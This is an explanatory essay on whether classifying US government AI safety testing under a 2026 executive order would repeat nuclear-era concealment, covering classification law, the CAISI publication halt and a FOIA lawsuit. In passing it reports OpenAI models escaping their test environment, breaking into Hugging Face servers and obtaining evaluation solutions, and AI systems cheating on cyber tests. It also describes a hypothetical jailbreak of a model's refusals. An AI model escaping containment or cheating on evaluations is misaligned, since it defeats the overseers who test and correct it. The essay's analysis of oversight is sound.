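# Would a classified tier of AI safety information repeat nuclear-era concealment?

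## What does it mean to classify AI safety information?

Classification is a government's formal decision that disclosing certain information would damage national security. Only people with a security clearance and a need to know may then see it. The United States has long classified war plans, codes and intelligence sources, and it now classifies part of its AI testing as well. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, agencies assess the cyber abilities of new models through a classified process (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Tests like these can show what a model can do and how its safeguards fail. Some of the results would help attackers, and some would help the people they might target. In the nuclear era, officials sometimes used secrecy to hide accidents and contamination from the people harmed, which raises the question of whether a classified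 tier of AI testing would be used the same way.

Suppose a government laboratory tests a new model on a copy of a hospital's computer network. The model gets in through a flaw in remote-access software that thousands of hospitals use, and it reaches the machines that control the infusion pumps. The developer trained the model to refuse such work, but the testers persuade it to comply in an afternoon. Whom may the laboratory tell? The hospitals, their patients, the developer, the software maker and Congress would all want to know, but so would a ransomware gang. Federal planning for such attacks already includes hospitals. The June order names rural hospitals among the operators that should get better defensive tools, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Shifts US AI Policy Toward National Security* (2026).

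### Who may classify, and on what grounds

What it means to classify information depends mostly on *Executive Order 13526*, which Barack Obama signed in 2009. Presidents have issued such orders since Harry Truman's in 1951. The Department of Justice notes in its guide to the Freedom of Information Act (the law under which anyone can request federal records) that the Trump and Biden administrations retained Obama's version. Former national security officials still treat it as the governing text in The Steady State's *An Open Letter to Current Federal National Security Employees Regarding Classification*, and no president appears to have amended it. Lauren Harper points out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (September 2026) that the system rests almost entirely on executive order, with nuclear weapons information as the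 main exception. A president could therefore rewrite most of the rules below without a vote in Congress.

An official may classify information only if it meets four conditions:

1. The official is an "original classification authority", meaning the President, the Vice President, an agency head or other official whom the President has designated, or someone to whom one of these has delegated the power in writing.
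2. The government owns the information, controls it, or produced it or had it produced.
3. The information falls into one of eight categories. The hospital test fits most easily under the "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of systems and infrastructure relating to national security. Another category covers scientific and technological matters relating to national security.
4. The official determines that unauthorized disclosure "reasonably could be expected" to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

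The fourth condition also sets the level. Information is Confidential if its disclosure could be expected to cause damage, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be "exceptionally grave". An official who has significant doubt about the level must choose the lower one, and must leave the information unclassified if there is significant doubt about whether to classify it. An official who does classify information must also set a date or event that ends the classification.

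An official could probably meet the damage standard for the hospital test by writing that a hostile state might copy the method and shut down hospitals during a war. The official would need an argument like this because the order defines national security as the national defense or foreign relations of the United States, and a break-in at a hospital is primarily a crime and a danger to patients. According to the Department of Justice guide, when someone sues for the records, the agency need only show that harm could reasonably be expected, and judges accept that any forecast of harm is speculative to some extent. One appeals court remarked that "pertains", the word that ties information to a category, is "not a very demanding verb". Harper, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls "damage to the national security" a vague phrase and wants Congress to define it strictly. She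 notes that the CIA sometimes insists on keeping a document secret after the State Department has approved its release.

Original classification authorities make only a small fraction of classification decisions. Anyone who summarizes or quotes a classified document, or who follows a written classification guide, carries the marking over into the new document. The order calls this derivative classification, and it requires no classifying authority. By the Knight First Amendment Institute's account, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones in 2017, the last year with government-wide figures. The oversight office stopped publishing the counts because the agencies' data were so poor.

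For AI testing, then, the wording of the guide matters more than any analyst's judgment. Suppose a guide has an entry reading "results of cyber tests on frontier models: Secret" (frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). Every later report on the hospital test would be marked Secret, including the pages about the failed refusals, and the analysts who wrote those reports could challenge the marking but not remove it. Even the officials who can remove it often make errors. According to an Air Force notice described in ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* (October 2026), hundreds of Department of War officials hold original classification authority and rely on outdated programs, which leads to high error rates and frequent overclassification.

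### Who may see it

A person needs three things to see classified information: a favorable decision on eligibility (the clearance), a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know. The White House order defines a need to know as a determination within the executive branch that the person requires specific information to "perform or assist in a lawful and authorized governmental function". Being in danger doesn't meet this definition, so a patient whose infusion pump an attacker could reach would have no need to know the hospital finding, despite an obvious interest in it.

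The hospital is in a somewhat better position. Agencies may share classified information with public health and medical bodies and with private operators of critical infrastructure, if the individuals who receive it meet the three conditions. A large hospital chain might employ a cleared security chief, but a rural hospital probably does not. When there is an imminent threat to life, the order also lets an agency head or a designee authorize disclosure to people who would not otherwise qualify. The information stays classified, and the agency must disclose as little as possible to as few people as possible. A security chief who learned of the flaw this way could disconnect the software but could not freely tell the nurses why.

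The better remedy is to classify less of the report. Officials must mark which portions of a document are classified, and if the classified portion is small, they should move it to a separate addendum whenever practicable. The laboratory could then tell every hospital in the country to update its remote-access software and keep the method of attack in the classified addendum.

### The ban on classifying to hide wrongdoing

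Section 1.7 of the White House order bars officials from classifying information, or keeping it classified, to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative mistakes. They also may not use classification to spare anyone embarrassment, whether an individual, an organization or an agency, to restrain competition, or to hold back information that does not need protection for national security. The ban on restraining competition could matter in AI, where a secret finding about one company's model may be very valuable to its rivals. The section also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security.

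President Reagan's 1982 order on national security information already contained the ban in nearly the same words. An official who knowingly, willfully or negligently classifies information in breach of the order can be reprimanded, suspended, removed or stripped of the power to classify.

Its weakness is the phrase "in order to", which makes the official's motive decisive. Suppose the agency that ran the hospital test had advised the developer that the model's refusals were good enough. The official who classifies the result may fear ransomware gangs and may also be relieved that nobody will read about the advice. The classification stands unless someone can show that the official's reason was to hide the advice. People who already hold the information are best placed to object. The order encourages them to challenge a marking they think improper, protects them from retribution, and lets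 them appeal to an interagency panel. In its letter, The Steady State reminds serving officials of this, citing numerous recent allegations that claims of classification serve to conceal embarrassing information, though the signatories do not vouch for any particular allegation.

### Restricted Data, and other ways to keep a secret

Nuclear weapons information follows a different rule. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it, without any official having to classify it. The category covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy, except for data that the government has declassified or removed from the category. In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Zhang and Henderson explain that ordinary classified information is "born in the open"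 and becomes secret only when the government acts, whereas Restricted Data is "born secret", even if a student works it out alone. Executive Order 13526 does not change this rule.

The rule applies even to people who never had access to a government secret. In 1979 Howard Morland used interviews and public material to write an article for *The Progressive* magazine on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government sued to stop it. Its lawyers conceded that the science was in the public domain but argued that the danger came from putting certain concepts together for the first time, and the court granted a preliminary injunction. Zhang and Henderson argue that an AI model that assembled bomb instructions from public sources could fall under the same law, and that an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) might itself be "born secret" if someone could retrieve such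 information from it. Their argument rests on their reading of the statute and of a single non-binding case, and it would cover only nuclear information. No statute makes a finding about hospital networks secret automatically, so someone has to decide to classify it and can be asked for reasons.

Classification also differs from the secrecy that AI companies already practice. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because rivals lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect, but a rival who discovers it independently may use it. A nondisclosure agreement is a contract that binds only the people who sign it. Export controls are government rules that restrict the transfer of listed technology to foreign countries and foreign nationals, and they generally don't cover published information. A developer that wanted to warn hospitals could not waive a classification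 decision, but it could give up its own trade secrets and release its staff from their agreements, and export law would seldom prevent it from warning an American hospital.

### Five kinds of AI safety information

"AI safety information" is too broad a category to classify or publish as a whole. The hospital test alone produces several kinds of information, which differ in their value to attackers and to the people at risk.

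| Kind | In the hospital case | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Details an attacker could use | The software flaw, and the wording that got past the model's refusals | Attackers, immediately; the software maker and the developer, to repair both |
| Capability findings | The model can break into a hospital network | Hospitals and legislators deciding how much to spend on defense; attackers choosing a tool |
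| Safeguard failures | The refusals gave way in an afternoon | The developer's customers and regulators; attackers, who learn that it is worth trying |
| Incident records | A log of a real break-in at a clinic, with the date the developer heard of it | Patients, courts and other clinics |
| Rules and thresholds of the tests | The score at which the government treats a model as dangerous, and what happens then | Developers, Congress and voters; a developer that wants to stay just under the line |

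A capability finding is about what a model can do. A safety finding is about how a model, its safeguards or its developer failed or held up, which includes safeguard failures and most incident records. The distinction matters because the case for secrecy is strongest for the exploit and the wording, and weakens as the information becomes more about the developer's conduct. The date on which a company learned of a break-in is of little use to an attacker but very useful to a patient's lawyer. These kinds of information can overlap, since a statement that the safeguards failed shows attackers where to look, and an incident log may contain the exploit itself. The eight categories in the White House order do not follow these lines, and one report on the hospital test could easily contain all five kinds.

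### When secrecy becomes concealment

Concealment here means withholding information about a hazard or wrongdoing from those harmed, or from those who could correct it, when security did not require it. This definition does not depend on motive, so it covers more than the ban in section 1.7. An official who classifies the whole hospital report as Secret out of caution, and so keeps the hospitals from learning that they should update their software, has concealed a hazard without breaking the ban.

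The hard part is deciding what security required, which has to be judged separately for each piece of information and each person. Telling a hospital to update a particular piece of software probably wouldn't have given an attacker much, since companies issue such notices all the time, although attackers do study updates to find the flaws they repair. Publishing the full method before an update existed would certainly have helped an attacker.

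So a secret can pass the test and still hurt people. Suppose the software maker needs four months to produce an update. Publishing the flaw before then would expose every hospital that uses the software, so an official is right to keep it secret. But during those months, a hospital that might have taken its pumps off the network leaves them connected, and a patient who might have gone elsewhere does not. If an attacker finds the flaw independently, secrecy will have harmed those people while protecting everyone else.

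The White House order does allow for this conflict. In "exceptional cases" the public interest in disclosure may outweigh the need to protect properly classified information, and the agency should then declassify it. But the Federation of American Scientists' *On Declassification of “Properly Classified” Information* (2016) noted that the order provides no formal mechanism for raising the question. Freedom of Information requests cannot obtain properly classified material, and internal challenges test only whether the classification was proper. The head of the agency or its senior classification official decides at their own discretion, and the provision gives the hospitals no right they could enforce in court.

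## How much US AI safety testing is already secret?

The US government now appears to publish almost nothing about how particular frontier models perform in its tests, and classification explains only part of this. Executive Order 14409 creates a classified process for measuring how well models can attack computer systems, and the hypothetical hospital test would probably fall under it. But White House officials have also reportedly told a civilian testing center to stop publishing its assessments. They have declined to release the rules under which companies hand over models for review, though in August 2026 one official described those rules as unclassified. Developers can still publish their own test results and incident reports.

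### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026. Section 3 of its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a review of new models. The NSA is the military's signals intelligence agency, and most of what it does is classified. The review works like this:

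1. The agencies develop a "classified benchmarking process" to assess "advanced cyber capabilities". A benchmark is a standard set of tasks on which testers can score different models.
2. The director of the NSA determines the threshold at which a model counts as a covered frontier model, after consulting the National Cyber Director (who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House), the president's science adviser and others.
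3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets the threshold.
4. If the model does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

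The 30 days run before the release to partners, so the public gets the model last. According to Mondaq, an earlier plan would have allowed 90 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order does not define a covered frontier model, so the text does not show which models it covers.

The agencies are supposed to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order doesn't define what is appropriate. In a June letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), Senator Ted Budd reads the order as leaving that choice to the NSA director, although the relevant sentence may only be about the threshold. Hospitals are not on the list of recipients, so they would have to rely on section 2 of the order, which creates a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute patches. The White House launched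 the clearinghouse in July as GOLD EAGLE. A hospital could receive a patch for its remote-access software through it without learning that an AI model had broken in through the flaw.

Nondisclosure terms add a second layer of secrecy. The government receives a covered model subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. These seem designed to protect the developer, whose model would be valuable to thieves or rivals. But the order does not specify whether they cover only the model or also the testers' findings. If they cover the findings, an agency could decide that releasing a result would not harm national security and still be obliged to the company to keep it confidential.

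Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Developers can therefore decline to take part, and the Congressional Research Service warned of gaps in coverage if major developers do. But refusing may be difficult in practice. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), from a nonprofit's lawsuit seeking the government's records on AI review, describes a directive issued to the developer Anthropic on June 12 by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. The bureau gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, and the directive led to the worldwide suspension of two of its models. The bureau lifted the controls on June 30. Mondaq suggests that participation may turn out to be close to mandatory, because companies that stay out risk national security scrutiny.

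### What the order leaves unclassified

Section 3 of the order applies the word "classified" only to the benchmarking process. Protect Democracy argues in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) that the review framework, the 30-day access period and the selection of trusted partners are therefore unclassified. That is the natural reading of the text, but officials could still classify particular documents under the general rules in Executive Order 13526.

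The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities. It excludes tests of whether a model would help someone make a chemical weapon, or whether it evades human control. It also excludes most safety findings, because the order concerns what a model can do rather than how well its developer restrained it. But capability and safety findings can appear in the same report, as in the hospital test, and carry the same marking.

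The order also doesn't restrict what developers disclose about their own models. In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on August 26. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, two outside evaluators that OpenAI had invited in, published their own analysis based on about 1,300 agent transcripts. Protect Democracy cites this in its complaint as proof that detailed disclosure can follow an incident within about six weeks. This is a good example, but OpenAI chose to publish, and a company with more to hide might not.

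### The halt at the civilian testing center

Before the order, the main government body testing new models was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian body within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that could publish its findings. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. The story, which the Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said CAISI was still testing models internally. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, but praised Cairncross and said the whole administration was working closely together.

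Secrecy may not have been the only motive. According to the same people, some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over model testing, and others were upset that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. In May, White House officials had also told CAISI to take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company.

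In his letter asking that CAISI be allowed to publish "to the extent possible", Senator Budd cites two assessments, both of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The first, from September 2025, found security weaknesses, and the second, from May 2026, covered a later model. Budd's office credits this work with helping American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms. NIST's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave it access to their major models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing. So even before June, the public had no assurance of reading what CAISI found about an American model.

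The assessments had not come back by November. The center has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) because the administration now calls AI "super intelligence". It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (November 2026). Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics fear this could lead the center to alter or mute its findings in deference to the industry, while others think closeness to the president might bring it prominence and money. The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. A staff shortage could explain some of the lack of publications, but probably not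 a halt that reportedly began within about a week of the order.

The center does still put out other work:

- In October it issued ten voluntary practices with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They deal with AI agents that bypass their operators' controls without instruction, and include notifying the government, as described in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.
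- Later that month Scale AI, a private company, released a 600-question chemistry benchmark that it had developed with the center. Scale tried it on about 30 models and found that they mostly went on to answer a question even when they recognized that the answer might have a harmful use, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.
- On November 24 the center asked for public comment on draft guidance, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the help a model gives someone beyond what they could already do.

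The Scale release shows that a finding about weak safeguards can still reach the public if a private partner publishes it. But none of the three is the center's own assessment of a named model, which is what the reported instruction stopped.

Nobody has reported that an official classified the missing assessments. The safeguards in Executive Order 13526, such as the required end date and the right to challenge a marking, apply only to classified information, so an instruction not to publish comes with none of them. The only reported limit on the halt was that it would last while agencies implemented the order, and it continued after the deadline for the benchmark and the framework passed on August 1.

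### The framework that only the companies have read

The rules for the voluntary review were also due on August 1. On August 3 an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was complete but would not describe it. The official reportedly said that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Companies went to the White House the next day to review the framework. Forlini (2026), in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that only a select group of companies that may choose to take part would know the details. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among those at the meeting, and that the attendees agreed to the arrangement. Forlini called the document a current draft, while the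 official had called it complete, so the companies may have had a chance to change it, though no public record shows whether they did.

Protect Democracy alleged on September 1 that neither Congress nor the public had seen the rules. In an August letter released by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), senators asked for an account of how the administration decides that a model is risky enough to justify restricting its release, its export or its customers. They wanted the account within 30 days and in unclassified form, with a classified annex if necessary.

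Little is known about the framework's contents. It covers models whose developers do not release their code, according to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that officials were considering extending it to open models. Fortune reported that the public and much of the industry still did not know which models qualify, at what threshold, or who the trusted partners are.

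### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

On August 7 Protect Democracy filed Freedom of Information Act requests with the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Bureau of Industry and Security, and the Treasury. It asked for the framework's text, and for the participants, terms and legal authority of both the framework and GOLD EAGLE. It also asked for fast handling because new models were going through the review.

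The cyber director's office answered on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days, citing limited resources. The Bureau of Industry and Security and the Treasury did not respond on expedited handling within the ten days the law allows, and the science office asked for delivery by another route. Protect Democracy sued in the federal district court in Washington on September 1 and asked for an injunction that would have required the records by September 30. In its complaint, the group said it wanted the "unclassified procedural and contractual architecture" around the classified benchmarks and thresholds, not the benchmarks and thresholds themselves.

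In a September agreement with the government, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories, listed in a joint status report of September 15: the framework's text, records given to AI companies that disclose the terms of joining GOLD EAGLE, documents identifying the trusted partners, and records identifying the legal authority for both programs. On October 30 the government replied that it had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and would release none of them, even in part. Protect Democracy posted the letter and its index on its website, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes both in detail. Bot Mutiny is a small site, but The Information also saw the letter and reported the refusal in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

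The government relied on four of the Act's exemptions. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies that share information about cyber threats. Exemption 4 covers confidential commercial information, and Exemption 5 covers privileged communications, such as legal advice and internal deliberation.

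| Records | Pages | Withheld as classified? | Other grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31, 2026 | 7 | Yes (Exemption 1) | Protected by the 2015 statute (3); privileged (5) |
| 28 messages to AI labs identifying trusted partners, June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 46 | Yes (Exemption 1) | Protected by the 2015 statute (3); confidential customer lists (4) |
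| Draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24, 2026 | 7 | No | Privileged (5) |

The government claims that 53 of the 60 pages contain classified information. It also gives two other grounds for withholding each of those pages, and a judge would have to reject all three before ordering full release. The only record withheld solely as privileged is the draft order, which the government offered as its one document on the legal authority for the two programs. No record in the index is described as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

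The classification claim seems to conflict with what the official reportedly said in August. The official may have been careless or meant only part of the framework, or someone may have classified the document later. Executive Order 13526 allows this even after a member of the public has requested a record, but only document by document and with a senior official involved. The letter's wording doesn't settle the matter. As Bot Mutiny quotes it, disclosure could cause "grave damage", which matches neither the "serious" damage that defines Secret information nor the "exceptionally grave" damage that defines Top Secret information.

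Companies reviewed the framework in August, and the 28 messages went to AI labs. If these records were classified at the time, everyone who read them should have had a clearance and a need to know. They may have, since large developers employ cleared staff, but nothing public shows that the government checked.

The privilege claim over the framework also has a weakness. Privilege for internal deliberation protects advice given before a decision, and the administration has said the framework is finished. The government also claims the privilege for presidential communications, which can cover final documents and may be the stronger argument. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed his own request and told The Daily Signal that the agencies involved "do not have executive privilege".

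Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these grounds by November 6, and none appears to have followed by December.

### What critics and defenders disagree about

Most critics accept that the benchmark itself can stay secret. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify it but "no good reason to hide how the program works". In a letter of September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than two dozen other groups also concede that the government may have to withhold some portions. The groups, which range from Americans for Prosperity on the right to the Center for American Progress on the left, want the standards, requirements and structure of the review made public. They argue that sharing the framework only with the largest companies disadvantages smaller and open-source developers and makes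 it easier for those large companies to capture their regulator.

The administration's side has cited national security and the fact that the framework is still evolving as reasons for not publishing it, according to The Daily Signal. The second reason is weak because agencies publish drafts for comment all the time, as NIST did in November. The strength of the first depends on what the document contains. If its seven pages reveal the threshold, a hostile state could learn how capable a model must be before the NSA takes notice. But an agency can usually black out a number and release the rest, so a judge should look most closely at the government's claim that it cannot separate out any part of the document for release.

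The case for secrecy is stronger for the list of trusted partners. The partners have early access to models that are unusually good at breaking into computer systems, so publishing the list would help thieves choose targets. The government says it derived the list from customer lists that companies submitted in confidence. But early access is commercially valuable, and Protect Democracy argues that nobody can rule out favoritism without the names or the selection criteria. Publishing only the criteria would address much of that concern and reveal far less than publishing the names.

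Testers also have an ordinary reason for secrecy. Max Fenkell, who handles policy at Scale AI, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they do well on familiar questions without having the ability the questions are supposed to measure. This justifies keeping the questions private while testers use them, but it doesn't justify hiding the results. Nor does it require a security classification, since Scale withholds its own data without one.

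The critics' strongest complaint is about safety more than fairness. After the Hugging Face break-in, outside evaluators wanted to know whether the government's review includes tests for models that escape their test environment. Protect Democracy points out that the evaluators cannot find out, or tell whether the fixes they are working on duplicate federal requirements or conflict with them. The critics can show that people who might correct a gap in the tests are unable to look for one. None of them has identified a particular hazard that the withheld records conceal, which would be hard to do without seeing the records.

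### The American AI Security Act

The American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10, 2026, would make NSA review mandatory. Developers would lose the option they have under section 3 of the executive order to refuse to take part if they distrust the unpublished rules. Congress would also be building on a system whose current rules it may not have read. Two months before the bill was introduced, the Americans for Responsible Innovation letter had argued that legislators needed full access to the framework before writing rules for frontier models into law.

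If review became mandatory, the NSA would examine more models, but the public would still not learn which ones failed unless a statute also required publication. The executive order does not require anyone to publish results, thresholds or even the number of models tested.

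## What is the case for classifying AI findings, and which ones does it cover?

The case for classifying AI findings is strong for anything an attacker could follow as instructions, such as a working exploit or a laboratory protocol for a dangerous pathogen. It is much weaker for the fact that a safeguard failed, the fact that an accident happened, or the score at which a government treats a model as dangerous. Supporters of secrecy usually give one or two reasons at a time. Put together, the argument runs like this:

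1. Some findings would help attackers.
2. Nobody can take back a finding after publishing it.
3. The government knows things about attackers that make tests better, and it can't reveal them.
4. Developers can train their models on published tests, which makes the scores meaningless.
5. Developers will share more with testers who keep the results secret.

The government should therefore classify some tests and results. Each premise is at least partly true, but the premises cover different information, and several support only ordinary confidentiality, which doesn't require security clearances.

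### Some findings would help attackers

Hardly anyone disputes this. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some research on dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities "could be sensitive to share". Eliciting a capability means getting a model to perform at its best, for example by giving it tools or extra training. Testers have to do this because a weak attempt would make the model look safer than it is. But a better method for getting a model to produce an attack would also help anyone who wanted to misuse the model.

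How much a finding helps an attacker depends on what they already have. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares an attacker's resources to the rungs of a ladder. Some are already there, such as money, skills or a laboratory, and AI can add others. An explanation of uranium enrichment, for example, doesn't supply centrifuges. In one study that CSIS describes, nonexperts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants found that mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage process. A leaked protocol would probably be most useful to someone who already has a laboratory, whereas many people with a laptop could use the exploit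 from the hospital test.

Semafor's *View* gives a different reason for secrecy: knowledge of offensive cyber capabilities could give the US government a strategic head start. The columnist also points out that nobody approves drugs or tests cars by secret methods, and that a wholly secret process doesn't inspire confidence. Secrecy for the sake of a head start can work against the people at risk. A government that wants to use the hospital flaw against a foreign network has a reason not to tell the software maker, which would leave American hospitals that use the same software exposed.

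### Nobody can take back a published finding

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) puts this premise into practice. The benchmark, produced by an industry consortium, measures how well AI systems resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. The consortium treated every decision to disclose as irreversible and judged each by the worst realistic harm rather than the expected harm. It published an overall grade for each system but pooled the results for each type of hazard across all the systems. Readers can therefore learn which system resisted best overall and which hazards the systems handled worst, but not which system is most likely to help with a particular crime.

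Publication can't be undone, which is a good reason to delay it, since an official can publish next year what she withholds today. It is a weaker reason for permanent secrecy, because withholding information can also cause irreversible harm, such as a patient's death.

MLCommons found a drawback of this kind in its own results. It showed its plans to outside experts before publication, and child-safety experts advised that a system-by-system breakdown of the results on child sexual exploitation would be valuable to organizations that respond to such exploitation. The consortium now expects to publish that breakdown in future releases, with margins of error. An agency with a classified result could consult only people with clearances, and few of those are likely to work for a child-protection charity.

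### The government knows things it can't reveal

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models much as CAISI does in the United States. AISI explains in its 2024 post *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that working out how a model could lead to real harm often requires "highly sensitive information" about threat actors and specific paths to harm. If an intelligence agency knows that a hostile state's hackers keep failing at one stage of an attack on hospital networks, for example, testers should check whether a new model can get past that stage. But publishing the test would show the hackers how closely someone was watching them.

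Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. A tester who asks a model about bomb design has to know the right answer, which may be Restricted Data. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic began working in April 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

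Some of the work later became public. Anthropic announced that it and the agency had built a classifier, an AI system that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, and that it was 96 percent accurate in preliminary testing. Anthropic could publish this figure even though the project began in a top secret environment. Readers have to take the figure partly on trust, since they can't check it against the classified knowledge behind it. Still, this premise justifies classifying the intelligence and the questions that would reveal it, but only rarely the overall result. It doesn't apply to tests that use no intelligence, such as one on a copied hospital network with ordinary commercial software.

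### Developers can train on published tests

This was Scale AI's reason for keeping its chemistry questions private, and it applies to the questions but not to the results. Models themselves have since become a threat to tests. CSIS describes how the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 obtained solutions to the cyber evaluation they were taking. The same month, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

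The Hugging Face case supports better security more than classification. The models had to break in to get the solutions, so keeping the solutions off the public internet wasn't enough to protect them. A classified network might have protected them better, but so might an unclassified network with no internet connection.

Tests also don't stay useful for long. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that evaluations "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". A test is saturated when the best models score so well that it no longer distinguishes between them. Once testers retire a saturated test, they no longer need to keep its questions secret to preserve its usefulness.

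### Developers share more with testers who keep quiet

Outside testing poses risks for developers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, explain that testers who can retrain a model and examine its safety filters learn how to get around those filters, which would help attackers if the testers leaked it. Testers who work for several companies might also carry trade knowledge from one to another. A company might suffer "reputational damage if concerning model behaviours became public", but section 1.7 bars officials from classifying a finding to spare a company that embarrassment.

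Charnock and colleagues think that leaks are unlikely and that companies can probably manage the risk. They suggest nondisclosure agreements, temporary accounts, staff screening and reading rooms on company premises. Companies in other industries already use all of these measures with their auditors, and none of the measures requires the government to classify anything.

The evidence that developers need secrecy before they will share is weak. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that developers gave CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards, and that CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments. So developers are willing to work under classification. But CAISI was still publishing assessments at the time. When the White House moved to stop it from publishing them, OpenAI talked to officials about the importance of preserving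 CAISI's power, according to the Hindustan Times. Developers also let AISI switch off their cyber filters, although AISI publishes a great deal.

AISI did lose some access in September 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites reports that the White House had asked both companies not to give AISI their newest models until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official explained that "they're American companies". Earlier that month Anthropic had declined to give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model before release, and according to AISI's director, no organization outside the United States had access to it. None of the reported explanations includes a fear of what AISI might publish. Developers might still share more with a tester that published nothing, but nobody seems to have shown that they do.

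### Which findings the argument covers

The premises apply very unevenly to the five kinds of AI safety information.

| Kind | What the argument covers | What a government could still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Details an attacker could use | Nearly everything, at least until a repair exists | Which software to update, when an update is ready |
| Capability findings | The method that got the result out of the model | What the model did, how often, and against what defenses |
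| Safeguard failures | The wording that worked, until the developer fixes the problem | That the refusals failed, and how long it took |
| Incident records | Any exploit in the log | What happened, whom it affected, and when the developer knew |
| Rules and thresholds of the tests | Questions still in use, and any intelligence behind them | What the tests cover, what counts as dangerous, and what happens then |

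The case for secrecy is strongest for pathogen protocols. A software maker can often fix a flaw within months, and the exploit then loses much of its value. Protecting a whole population against a new virus is harder, so a dangerous protocol may need to stay secret for much longer.

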